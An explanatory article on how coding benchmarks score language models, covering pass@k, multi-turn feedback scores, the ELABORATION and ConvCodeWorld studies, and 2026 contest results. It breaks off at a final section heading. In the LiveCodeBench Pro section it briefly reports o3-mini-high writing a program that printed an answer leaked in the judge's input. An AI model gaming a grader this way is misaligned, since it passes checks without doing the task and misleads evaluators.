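# Testing language models on problem solving with step-by-step feedback

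## One-attempt scores and scores with feedback

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can write prose and computer code. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Most programming benchmarks allow one try at each problem and score a model by the share of problems it solves. But people who write software with a model rarely stop at one try. They run the program, find a fault, describe it and ask for a new version. Newer tests imitate this exchange by giving the model feedback on its answer and letting it revise, for a set number of rounds. The two kinds of test can rank the same models differently because researchers compute their scores differently.

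### From a problem to a pass or a fail

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and an English description of what the function should do, often with a few examples, and writes the body. One description asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, the sum of the 5 at position 0 and the 7 at position 2. Software then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage, and checks it against test cases, 7.7 per problem on average. The program passes only if it gets every test right.

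These test cases are called hidden tests, because the model does not see them while it works. Programming contests, the source of many harder benchmarks, also use hidden tests. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models for such contests, describes a contest problem as a statement, public tests that contestants can read, and private tests that decide the verdict. Without the private tests, a program could pass by storing the published answers. Contest judges also impose strict limits on time and memory, so a program with sound logic but a slow algorithm gets no credit, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CP-Agent*.

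Researchers used to score a model's code by how closely its text resembled a known correct program, instead of running it. But two correct programs can look nothing alike, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce answers from that data. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, because their model had been trained on code from GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

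A model's one-attempt score, which most papers write as pass@1, is the share of problems it solves with its first program and no feedback. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, scored 28.8% on HumanEval. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the best results on the same problems above 95%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, still gives pass@1 on HumanEval and on 500 problems from a similar set called MBPP, with one program per problem.

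### Several independent attempts

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a researcher can also ask how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. This is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem passes every test. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and look for a success, but the result then swings a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their paper), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

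pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct program, and one minus the fraction is the chance that it contains at least one.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five, so the estimated chance that at least one of five programs passes is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − 0.7⁵, which uses the observed success rate of 0.3 and gives 0.83, is biased low.

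Pass@k rises steeply with k. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 77.5% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that someone has the hidden tests and can pick out the program that works, which Chen and colleagues describe as an oracle. When they instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, the share fell to 44.5%. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) addresses this problem with a score called n@k, in which the model writes k programs but may submit only n of them to the hidden tests, like a contestant who is penalized for wrong submissions. Pass@k is the special case in which the model submits all k programs, so it is the upper limit of n@k.

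### What these scores leave out

Two programs can both fail the problem about odd numbers at even positions, though one is much closer to correct. The first always returns zero. The second is correct except that it ignores the last number in the list. The problem description gives three examples: the list 5, 8, 7, 1 with the answer 12, the list 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 with the answer 9, and the list 30, 13, 24, 321 with the answer 0. The first program gets only the last example right, by luck. The second gets two of the three right and needs one small repair. Both score zero under pass-or-fail scoring. In *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) make the general complaint that a program which fails one edge case gets the same mark as one that fails everything, and they propose measures that give credit for partial progress.

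A strict score can leave out much of what a model achieves on hard problems. Chen and colleagues gave Codex a thousand tries at each interview-level problem in APPS, a collection of coding challenges, and it solved 3.70% of the problems. The figure rose to 7.94% when they also accepted programs that never gave a wrong answer but ran out of time on some tests. The strict score therefore left out more than half of the problems that met the looser standard.

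Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model can learn from failed attempts. Chen and colleagues suggested that drawing many samples approximates the way programmers go through several approaches and fix bugs. The approximation is loose because the attempts are independent, each starting from the same problem statement with no record of earlier ones. On one HumanEval problem, each program Codex wrote had a 0.005 chance of being correct. A hundred tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 0.39, but the hundredth is exactly as likely to fail as the first, whereas a programmer would normally have learned something from 99 failures. For this reason, *ICPC-Eval*, a benchmark of 118 problems from recent university programming contests, includes a score for repeated repair. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025), which introduces the benchmark, argues that pass@k does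 not capture a model's ability to reflect on its own answer.

### The feedback loop

In tests with feedback, the model revises its program instead of making independent attempts. It reads the problem and submits a program. If the program fails the hidden tests, the model receives feedback and submits a revision. Each round of feedback and revision is called a turn, and turns continue until a program passes or the model reaches the limit.

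*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a score of the same name that differs from pass@k in how the model draws its attempts. Under pass@k, the model draws every attempt from the same distribution, which depends only on the problem. Under Seq@K, the distribution for each attempt depends on the problem and on all earlier attempts and comments. Both scores count a problem as solved if any of the K attempts succeeds. Seq@5 allows five attempts and therefore at most four turns of feedback.

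In experiments by Yen and colleagues, pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68 across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Much of that correlation comes from the first attempt, which is the same in both. When the researchers subtracted the first attempt's score and compared only what attempts two to five added, the correlation was −0.08. On this evidence, models that gain a lot from extra independent tries are no more likely than others to gain a lot from feedback. The sample is small, and for each pairing the researchers used the most helpful detailed feedback they had tried, so the drop in correlation is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

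The spread between models also differs between the two kinds of score. On 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart under pass@5 and 51.7 points apart under Seq@5. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, the gap instead shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7. In both cases the feedback showed the model part of what the graders were checking, so the scores with feedback measure success given that information.

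That last point is one of several decisions the designer must make, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing them. The designer chooses who or what gives the feedback. A compiler costs almost nothing to run and reports syntax and type errors, but it cannot find flaws in the logic. Software that runs tests can report wrong outputs and crashes. Comments in ordinary language must come from a person or from a feedback simulator, which is a language model that takes the person's place.

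The commentator may also know more or less than the model. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) simulates two commentators. The novice puts compiler and test output into words and may add a guess, while the expert compares the model's program with the reference solution. Le and colleagues give their simulator the reference solution and some of the failing hidden tests, neither of which the model under test can see. This knowledge makes the advice more precise but risks leakage, in which the comments give away the solution or the tests. The stopping rule also gives the model some information, since it can infer from a request for another try that its last program was wrong.

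Most tests give feedback on a program's faults only after the model has finished writing it. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives separate feedback as the model reads the problem, chooses an algorithm, writes the code and debugs it. Feedback can be a bare verdict of failure, a list of failed test cases or a paragraph of advice.

Tests also differ in the number of turns and in how much of the conversation the model keeps. Han and colleagues define each revision in terms of the problem, the latest program and the latest feedback, while Yen and colleagues supply every earlier attempt with its comments. When Yen and colleagues replaced this record with a summary, success changed by less than two points on two coding benchmarks but dropped 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The same model may therefore score differently on two tests that differ only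 in how much of the conversation it keeps.

### Recall and mean reciprocal rank

Han and colleagues borrow two scores for feedback loops from research on search engines. Recall is the share of problems the model solves within n turns. Mean reciprocal rank also rewards solving problems in fewer attempts. Each problem scores 1 divided by the number of the attempt that succeeded, or 0 if none did, and the final score is the average. Seq@K is recall with a limit on attempts, and Refine@K, the score from *ICPC-Eval*, follows the same idea.

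A model's one-attempt score can differ from its score with feedback. Suppose it solves problem A on its first attempt and problem B on its fourth, but doesn't solve problem C within the limit.

| Problem | Successful attempt | One-attempt score | Recall | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

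Mean reciprocal rank gives the most credit to problems solved on the first attempt. A problem solved on the second attempt counts half as much, and one solved on the fourth counts a quarter as much. In results from Han and colleagues, with full test results and expert-level comments as feedback, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a slightly higher mean reciprocal rank than the older GPT-4 (65.3 against 64.8, on a scale of 100), although GPT-4 eventually solved more problems, with a recall of 92.5 against 86.2. GPT-4o scored higher on the first attempt, 50.8 against 46.0. For each problem solved later, both models received, on average, about 0.4 of the credit for a first-attempt solution, so they were about equally quick to repair a program. GPT-4o's small lead therefore came from its first answers, while GPT-4 repaired more programs. Mean reciprocal rank alone would mislead someone who wants to know how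 well a model uses feedback.

### When "Pass@1" does not mean one attempt

Some papers use the label "Pass@1" for scores that a model reached after many turns of help, because the model writes one program at each turn and the researchers record whether it passes. *MulFeRL* (2026), a paper on training models with verbal feedback, reports Pass@1 after each revision turn, and Yang and colleagues use the label for results that may include ten rounds of comments at every stage. In CP-Agent, which Wang and colleagues built around an existing model, Pass@1 refers to a single submission, but the system can run tools and its own tests before it submits. None of these figures is comparable with the 28.8% that Codex scored on HumanEval with one attempt and no feedback.

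In one table, Han and colleagues report a Pass@1 for GPT-4 of 46.0 at "turn 0", its first answer, and 92.5 at turn 10. The 46.0 is a one-attempt score, but the 92.5 is recall after up to ten revisions, guided by a simulator that had read the reference solution. The same 92.5 appears for GPT-4 in their recall results with full test output and expert-level comments.

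## A four-stage test with simulated programmers

A score after several turns of feedback can show that the feedback helped, but not which part of the task the model needed help with. The model may have misread the problem, chosen an algorithm that is too slow, implemented it incorrectly or overlooked a bug. ELABORATION, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is designed to distinguish these cases. It divides the task into comprehension, planning, coding and debugging, and a feedback simulator comments on the model's work at each stage.

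### The problems and their annotations

Yang and colleagues collected 8,320 problems published between October 2011 and November 2024 on two contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder. Both sites give harder problems more points, and the researchers used the points to sort them into 3,642 easy, 2,098 middle and 2,580 hard problems. They left out the problems worth the most points, which they considered too difficult for the language models of the time, so the "hard" problems in ELABORATION are not the hardest on the sites.

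Each problem has about 14 test cases. When a site published no test cases, GPT-4o generated 15 inputs, programs known to be correct produced the outputs, and human programmers checked the results.

The researchers also attached notes to every problem so that a commentator could give informed advice without solving it from scratch. Clarifications state the requirements and constraints, averaging 8.1 per easy problem and 12.1 per hard one. Algorithm summaries define the methods that solve the problem and outline them in pseudocode, a mixture of code and ordinary English. Each problem also has about five reference solutions taken from correct submissions.

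o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, drafted the clarifications and summaries. Three copies of it worked on the notes, and two master's students in computer science reviewed the cases in which the copies disagreed. These two reviewers annotated 244 and 318 items. That is few next to 8,320 problems with several notes each, so most of the notes appear to rest on o1-mini's agreement with itself. If all three copies misread a problem in the same way, the error probably stayed in the dataset.

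### Four stages and two commentators

At the comprehension stage, the model restates what the program must do and within what limits. At the planning stage, it names an algorithm, explains the choice and writes pseudocode. It then writes the program in Python, and at the debugging stage it revises the program using compiler output and test results. After each step, the simulator either accepts the work or explains what is wrong with it. A stage ends when the simulator accepts the work or after ten turns, so one problem can take up to forty turns.

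Yang and colleagues give examples of feedback for each stage. During comprehension, a commentator might point out that the program must handle an empty list. During planning, if the problem asks for the shortest route through a network, the commentator might recommend Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, and explain why it fits. During coding, they might suggest a priority queue, a data structure that speeds up the algorithm by quickly finding the nearest unvisited point. During debugging, they might trace an endless loop to a flaw in the logic.

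o1-mini plays two commentators. The "student" stands for a programmer of intermediate skill and has only the problem, the model's work and o1-mini's own knowledge to go on. The "teacher" stands for an expert and also receives material from the dataset, which differs by stage.

| Stage | What the model writes | What only the teacher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Requirements and constraints in its own words | The annotated requirements and constraints |
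| Planning | An algorithm, reasons for it, pseudocode | The annotated algorithm and pseudocode |
| Coding | A Python program | The reference solutions |
| Debugging | A revised program | All the test cases |

The instructions forbid both commentators to write the program for the model, and at the planning stage they may not write the pseudocode either.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the student and the teacher with the eight queens puzzle, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Models often set up the board wrongly or forgot to check for conflicts. At the coding stage, the student advises the model to represent the board as a list of eight placeholder values and to prepare functions that check whether a placement is legal, but leaves the model to work out the checks. The teacher comes close to dictating the program, adding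 that the placeholder could be −1, listing the column and diagonals to check for each new queen, and explaining when to return the finished board.

### One problem from start to finish

Yang and colleagues print a complete record of the teacher coaching DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open model for writing code, on one problem, Codeforces 1994C. In the problem, a game character eats a run of neighbouring mushrooms from left to right. Each mushroom adds its toxicity to a running level. If the level rises above a limit x, it drops to zero and the character keeps eating. The program must count the runs that end with a level above zero.

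Suppose there are four mushrooms of toxicity 1 and the limit is 2. All four runs of one mushroom count, and so do the three runs of two. The two runs of three don't count, because the third mushroom raises the level to 3, which resets it to zero. The run of all four counts because the last mushroom then raises the level to 1, so the answer is 8.

The model's first restatement of the problem covered the input, the output and the size limits but left out the reset. The teacher gave a fuller description that included it, the model repeated that description, and the teacher approved.

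The model planned to use a sliding window, which moves along the row and tracks a stretch whose total stays within the limit. The teacher rejected this as the wrong algorithm, then recommended nearly the same one, reasoning that the task amounts to counting runs with a total of at most x. But that count leaves out runs in which the level recovers after a reset. In the small example, it includes the seven runs of one or two mushrooms but misses the run of four. The teacher then wrote complete pseudocode, against its instructions, and approved the model's copy.

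The model's program followed the flawed plan. The teacher objected that the program mishandled the reset, but still advised the model to count only runs whose total never exceeds x. The model sent back essentially the same program, and the teacher accepted it.

The fault became apparent only during debugging. The model used the compiler output to identify the reset as the problem, but its first repair left the method unchanged. The teacher listed several categories of error and again stated the wrong rule. The model then wrote a completely different program. For each starting mushroom, the new program finds the point of the first reset, counts the runs that end before it, and adds the number already computed for a fresh start after the reset. In the small example, the four starting points contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 8.

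In this record, the model succeeded at the debugging stage, but the error came from a plan that the teacher had approved two stages earlier. The teacher also approved the model's answer at the comprehension stage, but the model then did not follow the rule it had just restated.

### How much the feedback added

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models: o1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight open models from the Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families. They tested o1-mini only without feedback because it was new and expensive, and their averages cover the other twelve models. They separated problems published after a model's training data ended (unseen) from those that may have been in its training data (seen). The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

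| Problems | Model alone | With student | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, easy | 50.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 |
| Unseen, middle | 16.5 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| Unseen, hard | 3.4 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Unseen, overall | 23.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Seen, overall | 32.6 | 36.6 | 44.1 |

The overall figures are unweighted averages across the three difficulty levels, so the hard level counts as much as the easy one even though it has fewer problems.

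Yang and colleagues report that collaboration between humans and models improves performance by 7.0% on average. All the feedback behind this figure came from o1-mini. The figure matches the average of four gains. On unseen problems, which a model could not have memorized, feedback from a student without the answers added 3.1 percentage points, and feedback from a teacher with the answers added 9.3. On seen problems, the gains were 4.0 and 11.5 points. The separate gains are more useful than the average, which combines the student and the teacher.

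The teacher's feedback tripled the share of hard unseen problems that models solved. About nine in ten still remained unsolved, even though the teacher could consult correct programs and comment up to ten times at each stage.

Feedback also changed how the models compared with one another. The Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters share a training cutoff, so they faced the same unseen problems. Working alone, they solved 5.9%, 8.9% and 10.4% of them. With the teacher, they solved 16.3%, 15.8% and 16.5%, so the advantage of size almost disappeared. DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters went from 9.7% to 23.2%, which is more than the 33-billion-parameter version solved alone (20.7%). But the larger DeepSeek model reached 31.6% with the teacher and kept its lead.

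### Which stage needed the most help

To measure comprehension, o1-mini checked each model's restatement of a problem against the annotations. Average accuracy was 0.96 on easy problems, 0.93 on medium ones and 0.90 on hard ones. For planning, o1-mini checked whether the model had picked one of the suitable algorithms listed in the annotations. Planning accuracy was lower and fell faster with difficulty, from 0.72 on easy problems to 0.53 on medium ones and 0.41 on hard ones.

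Yang and colleagues also found that feedback helped most during coding and least during comprehension, on both seen and unseen problems. Simulated feedback at the debugging stage brought little improvement. They conclude that models easily understand problem statements but struggle to produce correct code.

Coding feedback also used the most tokens, or word fragments, which the researchers counted as a rough measure of the effort a person would have to put in. Planning feedback appeared to produce a larger gain per token, though they call this analysis preliminary. The result is plausible, since recommending a better algorithm takes few words and can affect the whole program. A teacher with limited time might therefore do better to check the plan first, even though comments on the code produced the largest total gain.

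### What the stage scores say about ability

Several features of the test make it doubtful that the models' results reflect strong comprehension, weaker planning and weak coding.

o1-mini, which wrote the comments, was a better programmer than the models it coached. Alone, it solved 59.3% of unseen problems, while the best coached model, GPT-4o with the teacher, solved 48.8%. The comparison is fair because the two models' training data ended only a month apart, so their unseen problems were nearly the same. Coached models beat o1-mini alone only on easy problems, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so by less than three points. A rise in a model's score may therefore reflect knowledge supplied by o1-mini or the annotations, rather than a skill that the model already had and needed only a nudge to use. The "student" was supposed to have intermediate skill, but the model playing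 it was the strongest problem solver in the experiment.

o1-mini also helped to write the annotations and then graded the models against them. Its own comprehension score was 0.99 at every level of difficulty, which is what one would expect when a model's answers are compared with its own notes. To check the grading, two master's students assessed each model by hand on 20 problems. On average, they found 18.2 restatements and 12.5 plans correct on every criterion. This supports the finding that planning is harder than comprehension, but their sample had ten easy problems, ten middle ones and no hard ones.

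A model can score well on planning without having a good plan. o1-mini picked an acceptable algorithm for 90% of hard problems but solved only 30.8% of the unseen hard ones. It may have chosen good methods and written faulty code. Another possible explanation is that naming a method leaves most of the solution undecided. For example, "dynamic programming" covers any method that builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem, and the hard part is often deciding which smaller versions to store.

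The teacher can also reveal more at some stages than at others. At the comprehension stage, its notes mostly restate the problem, which the model already has. At the coding stage, the teacher has read a correct program. A larger gain from coding feedback might mean that models are weakest at coding, or that the teacher has the most to tell them at that stage. Comments on the code can also repair mistakes in planning, and the improvement is then counted as a gain from coding feedback. In the eight queens example, much of the teacher's coding feedback describes the algorithm, and the mushroom program failed because of its plan.

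Yang and colleagues did not run a condition in which models had the same number of turns but no feedback. The nearest substitute is their test of five independent attempts per problem without feedback. The twelve models solved 26.4% of unseen problems on average this way, the same share as with the student's help. On seen problems the figures were 36.4% and 36.6%. The student's feedback was slightly better on hard unseen problems, at 5.5% against 4.2%. Overall, these results give little reason to think that the student's comments helped more than a few extra tries would have. Comments from the teacher, who had the answers, did help more.

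One could test a single stage more cleanly by giving the model a correct plan and checking whether it can write a correct program from that plan. If it can, the earlier failure was in planning.

### Failed programs, read line by line

Another way to locate a failure is to ask experts to read the program. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces and from university and school olympiads, and recruited medalists from such contests to analyze them. The medalists examined 125 rejected submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from similarly rated human contestants. For each program, they noted the judge's verdict, whether the failure came from the idea or the implementation, and whether the program failed the sample inputs printed in the problem statement.

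Most of o3-mini's failures began with a flawed idea for the algorithm. The medalists counted 34 more algorithm logic errors in its submissions than in the human ones, and 25 fewer implementation logic errors. Only human contestants forgot to initialize variables or got the input and output format wrong, and o3-mini's programs almost never crashed.

These differences come from comparing only failures, so they don't measure how often o3-mini made each kind of mistake across all the problems it tried. Both groups contain 125 rejected programs, so a contestant who rarely makes coding slips will have more failures of other kinds. The comparison shows what usually went wrong when o3-mini failed, but not that its ideas were worse than those of people with the same rating.

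The programs o3-mini wrote also had 45 more failures on the sample inputs. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the test conditions, because people can run their code before they submit it and o3-mini could not. A model with a compiler would catch many of these errors. The rest of the pattern may not hold for every model. The researchers believe, from preliminary checks, that most models share it, but they found that o4-mini-high, a later OpenAI model, produced an unprecedented number of compilation errors without tools. They suspect that it had learned to rely on a compiler during training.

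Some failures fit neither category well. On interactive problems, where the program must query the judge's software to find a hidden answer, o3-mini often gave up after little reasoning and submitted a token solution. In one case, a variant called o3-mini-high wrote a program that first checked whether the judge had accidentally included the answer as extra input, and printed it if so.

Performance by type of problem also suggests that the models' main weakness was coming up with ideas. They did well on problems that call for a known technique, such as a standard data structure, even when the code was long. They did much worse on game theory problems and problems that require constructing an example, where a short program is enough once the solver has spotted the pattern. Giving models ten independent attempts instead of one greatly improved their results on several of these harder types.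 Zheng and colleagues explain that a solver can often guess the pattern, and more attempts allow more guesses.

In ELABORATION, Yang and colleagues identify coding as the main difficulty, whereas the medalists found o3-mini's code to be its strength. The two studies tested different models, and o3-mini was newer and stronger than most of those in ELABORATION. But the studies also define coding problems differently, which explains part of the apparent conflict. In ELABORATION, feedback at the coding stage can correct an algorithm, as the mushroom and eight queens examples show. The medalists classified each error by its cause, regardless of when it was found.

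Zheng and colleagues discuss a problem that illustrates the difference. The task is to count the ways of dividing up to 200 students into groups so that the total imbalance stays within a limit t of at most 1,000. A group's imbalance is the gap between its highest and lowest values, and no value exceeds 500. Dynamic programming is the right method, and the first steps are fairly easy to see. The program sorts the values, then tracks how many groups are still open and how much imbalance has built up. In the obvious version, the running imbalance can reach the sum of all the students' values, up to 100,000, and the program needs roughly 4 billion steps. A better version adds up the gaps between neighbouring values. Because these gaps are never negative, the program can discard any case above t, and it needs about 40 million steps. A model that proposed the slow version would get full marks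 for planning in ELABORATION, because "dynamic programming" is the correct label. Its program would then run out of time, which would look like a coding problem, although the medalists would call it a flaw in the idea.

On this reading, the two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. ELABORATION's planning scores drop steeply as problems get harder, and the medalists also found that choosing and adapting the algorithm was the main obstacle. ELABORATION's gains by stage are better evidence of when help was useful than of where the mistake began.

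### Programming contests in late 2026

All these scores are from older models. Those in ELABORATION came out between August 2023 and November 2024, and the strongest in LiveCodeBench Pro came out in April 2025. In LiveCodeBench Pro, no model solved any problem in the hardest tier, and the best one-attempt score on medium problems was 53.5%.

AI systems have since overtaken the best human contestants. In July 2026, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Tokyo for 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. It won both divisions and solved two algorithm problems that no human finalist solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division it scored 8,300 points against the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every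 human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). AtCoder's finals have a reputation for problems that take a lot of thought and relatively little code, the kind on which the medalists had found o3-mini weakest. One of the problems took the system about three hours and several attempts.

A similar result followed in August 2026 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming contest for school students. OpenAI's entry had placed in the 49th percentile in 2024. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The NVIDIA run was unofficial, but it took place during the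 contest, without internet access and under the same limits on time and submissions. It used up to 760 graphics processors, so the scores compare a person with a large computing system.

Models have also improved without such resources. Ficek and colleagues gave several 2026 models one attempt at each problem in LiveCodeBench Pro. GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.2%. ELABORATION found that models have limited ability in competitive programming, but this is no longer true of strong models. A new version of the test would need harder problems to leave them room to improve with feedback.

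Feedback still helps the contest systems, although no person or simulated teacher comments on their work. In the olympiad, each problem has several parts, and the judge scores each part separately. NVIDIA's system submitted ten programs per problem in each of five rounds, and used the scores and some of its earlier programs to write the next batch. During development on the 2025 problems, the larger of the two models improved from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth, and the smaller from 360.6 to 468.2. On problems from a 2025 university contest, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct, both models stopped improving after two or three rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that this verdict gave the models less information than separate scores for each part.

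## Experiments that change the kind of feedback

A list of failed tests contains more information than a verdict of right or wrong, and a comment from someone who has read the answer may contain more still. Researchers can measure the effect of this extra information by giving the same models the same problems and changing only the feedback. Two benchmarks came close to this design. In *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a model works in a database, a Linux command line or a Python interpreter and sees the output of each command. In *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a model can run Python code for up to five turns while it works on coding, mathematics and other problems. A simulated user either says only that an answer is wrong or also makes suggestions, which GPT-4 writes.

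InterCode and MINT both showed that the model that scores best in one attempt may not score best when models can use feedback over several turns. On InterCode's database questions, GPT-4 answered 9.1% correctly in one turn and Google's text-bison-001 answered 11.5%. With ten turns, GPT-4 reached 73.7% and text-bison-001 only 12.9%. The questions came without a description of the database, so much of GPT-4's gain probably came from looking up what the tables contained. In MINT, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 26.4% with one turn, against 12.1% for the lighter Claude Instant 1. With five turns, Claude Instant 1 led by 45.9% to 39.9%. Neither benchmark varied test results and comments independently, so their effects can't be separated.

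### Nine combinations of feedback

Han and colleagues built ConvCodeWorld to vary test results and written comments separately. They took 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks with an average of 5.6 tests per problem, and allowed up to ten turns. The feedback always includes the compiler's output. Test results are left out, given for the first three tests, or given for all the tests. Comments, which GPT-4o writes, are left out or written at a novice or expert level. This makes nine combinations.

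Han and colleagues' instructions to the simulator include an example of a program that should sort a list in ascending order but sorts it in descending order. The compiler reports no error because the program is valid Python. A failed test shows an input and the list the program should have returned. The novice repeats this error message, says the list is in the wrong order and guesses that a simpler method exists. The expert, who has the reference solution, can point to the comparison that needs reversing.

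The table gives recall, the percentage of problems solved within ten turns, for four of the 17 models in the main experiment.

| Feedback | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 50.8 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Compiler | 50.8 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Compiler, three tests | 60.5 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| Compiler, all tests | 67.6 | 70.5 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
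| Compiler, novice | 50.8 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Compiler, three tests, novice | 60.8 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Compiler, all tests, novice | 69.6 | 72.5 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
| Compiler, expert | 82.3 | 89.7 | 82.8 | 75.9 |
| Compiler, three tests, expert | 84.9 | 91.1 | 82.5 | 61.8 |
| Compiler, all tests, expert | 86.2 | 92.5 | 83.1 | 57.1 |

Compiler output alone added nothing for these models, because Python checks little before a program runs and the models rarely made the syntax errors it does catch. The novice comments also added nothing without test results, since the novice had no error to describe.

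Test results helped GPT-4 a great deal and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B hardly at all. In the condition with all the tests, the model sees the results of the same tests that decide its score, so this measures whether it can act on a complete fault report. With only three tests, the repaired program must also pass tests the model has not seen. DeepSeek-Coder gained 2.5 points from three tests and nothing more from the rest. When the novice put the results into words, the full set of tests did help it, raising recall from 43.3 to 48.2. GPT-4 gained only two points when the novice's words were added to the full results, so it could evidently work from the raw output.

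Expert comments had by far the largest effect. With them, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 82.8% of the problems, compared with 50.8% for GPT-4o in one attempt. DeepSeek-Coder's mean reciprocal rank, which penalizes slow repairs, was 53.3, also higher than GPT-4o's one-attempt score. The comparison is uneven because DeepSeek-Coder had ten revisions and advice from a commentator who had read the answer. With the same expert comments, GPT-4o solved 82.3%, about the same as DeepSeek-Coder.

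The order of the models changed as well. GPT-4o ranked first of the 17 on the first attempt but seventh with expert comments and no test results, while Qwen1.5-72B rose from twelfth to fifth. With test results alone, the four models that led on the first attempt stayed in the top four. The difference is plausible, because a model that receives only test results still has to work out the repair, whereas a model with expert comments mainly has to carry out instructions, and a model can be good at one without being good at the other.

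The models also ranked differently on speed and coverage. CodeQwen1.5-7B is a clearer example than the earlier comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Among the eight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, it had the highest first-attempt score and the highest mean reciprocal rank with expert comments. But it ranked only sixth in recall, solving 74.4% of the problems, compared with 82.8% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

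### When extra feedback does harm

Given expert comments, Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the problems. It solved 61.8% when Han and colleagues added the results of three tests, and 57.1% when they added the results of all the tests. The extra results were accurate and described the same faults as the comments. Han and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose track of the useful part when they receive several kinds of feedback at once, and point out that the larger Qwen1.5-72B improved from 84.4% to 87.2% with the same change.

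Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 80.9% to 83.7%. A drop this large was also unusual. Thirteen of the 17 models did better with expert comments and all the tests than with expert comments alone. Two of the other four lost less than two points, and CodeLlama-7B, the weakest model in the experiment, lost 6.5.

Results also depend on the kinds of feedback a model was trained with. ReflectionCoder is a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained further to revise programs using compiler output, full test results and comments like the novice's. With that combination, the 6.7-billion-parameter version solved 50.4% of the problems, compared with 48.2% for the model it started from. With expert comments alone, which it had not been trained on, it solved 79.1%, compared with 82.8% for the starting model. The 33-billion-parameter version scored 0.6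 points higher than its starting model with the combination and 4.0 points lower with expert comments alone.

Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. With full test results, it solved 72.7% of the problems, compared with 67.7% for the original Llama. With expert comments alone, it solved 82.0%, compared with 84.6% for the original. Both examples suggest that training can improve a model's use of one kind of feedback while weakening its use of another. But the evidence comes from only a few models, and most of the differences are small.

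### Replaying another model's conversations

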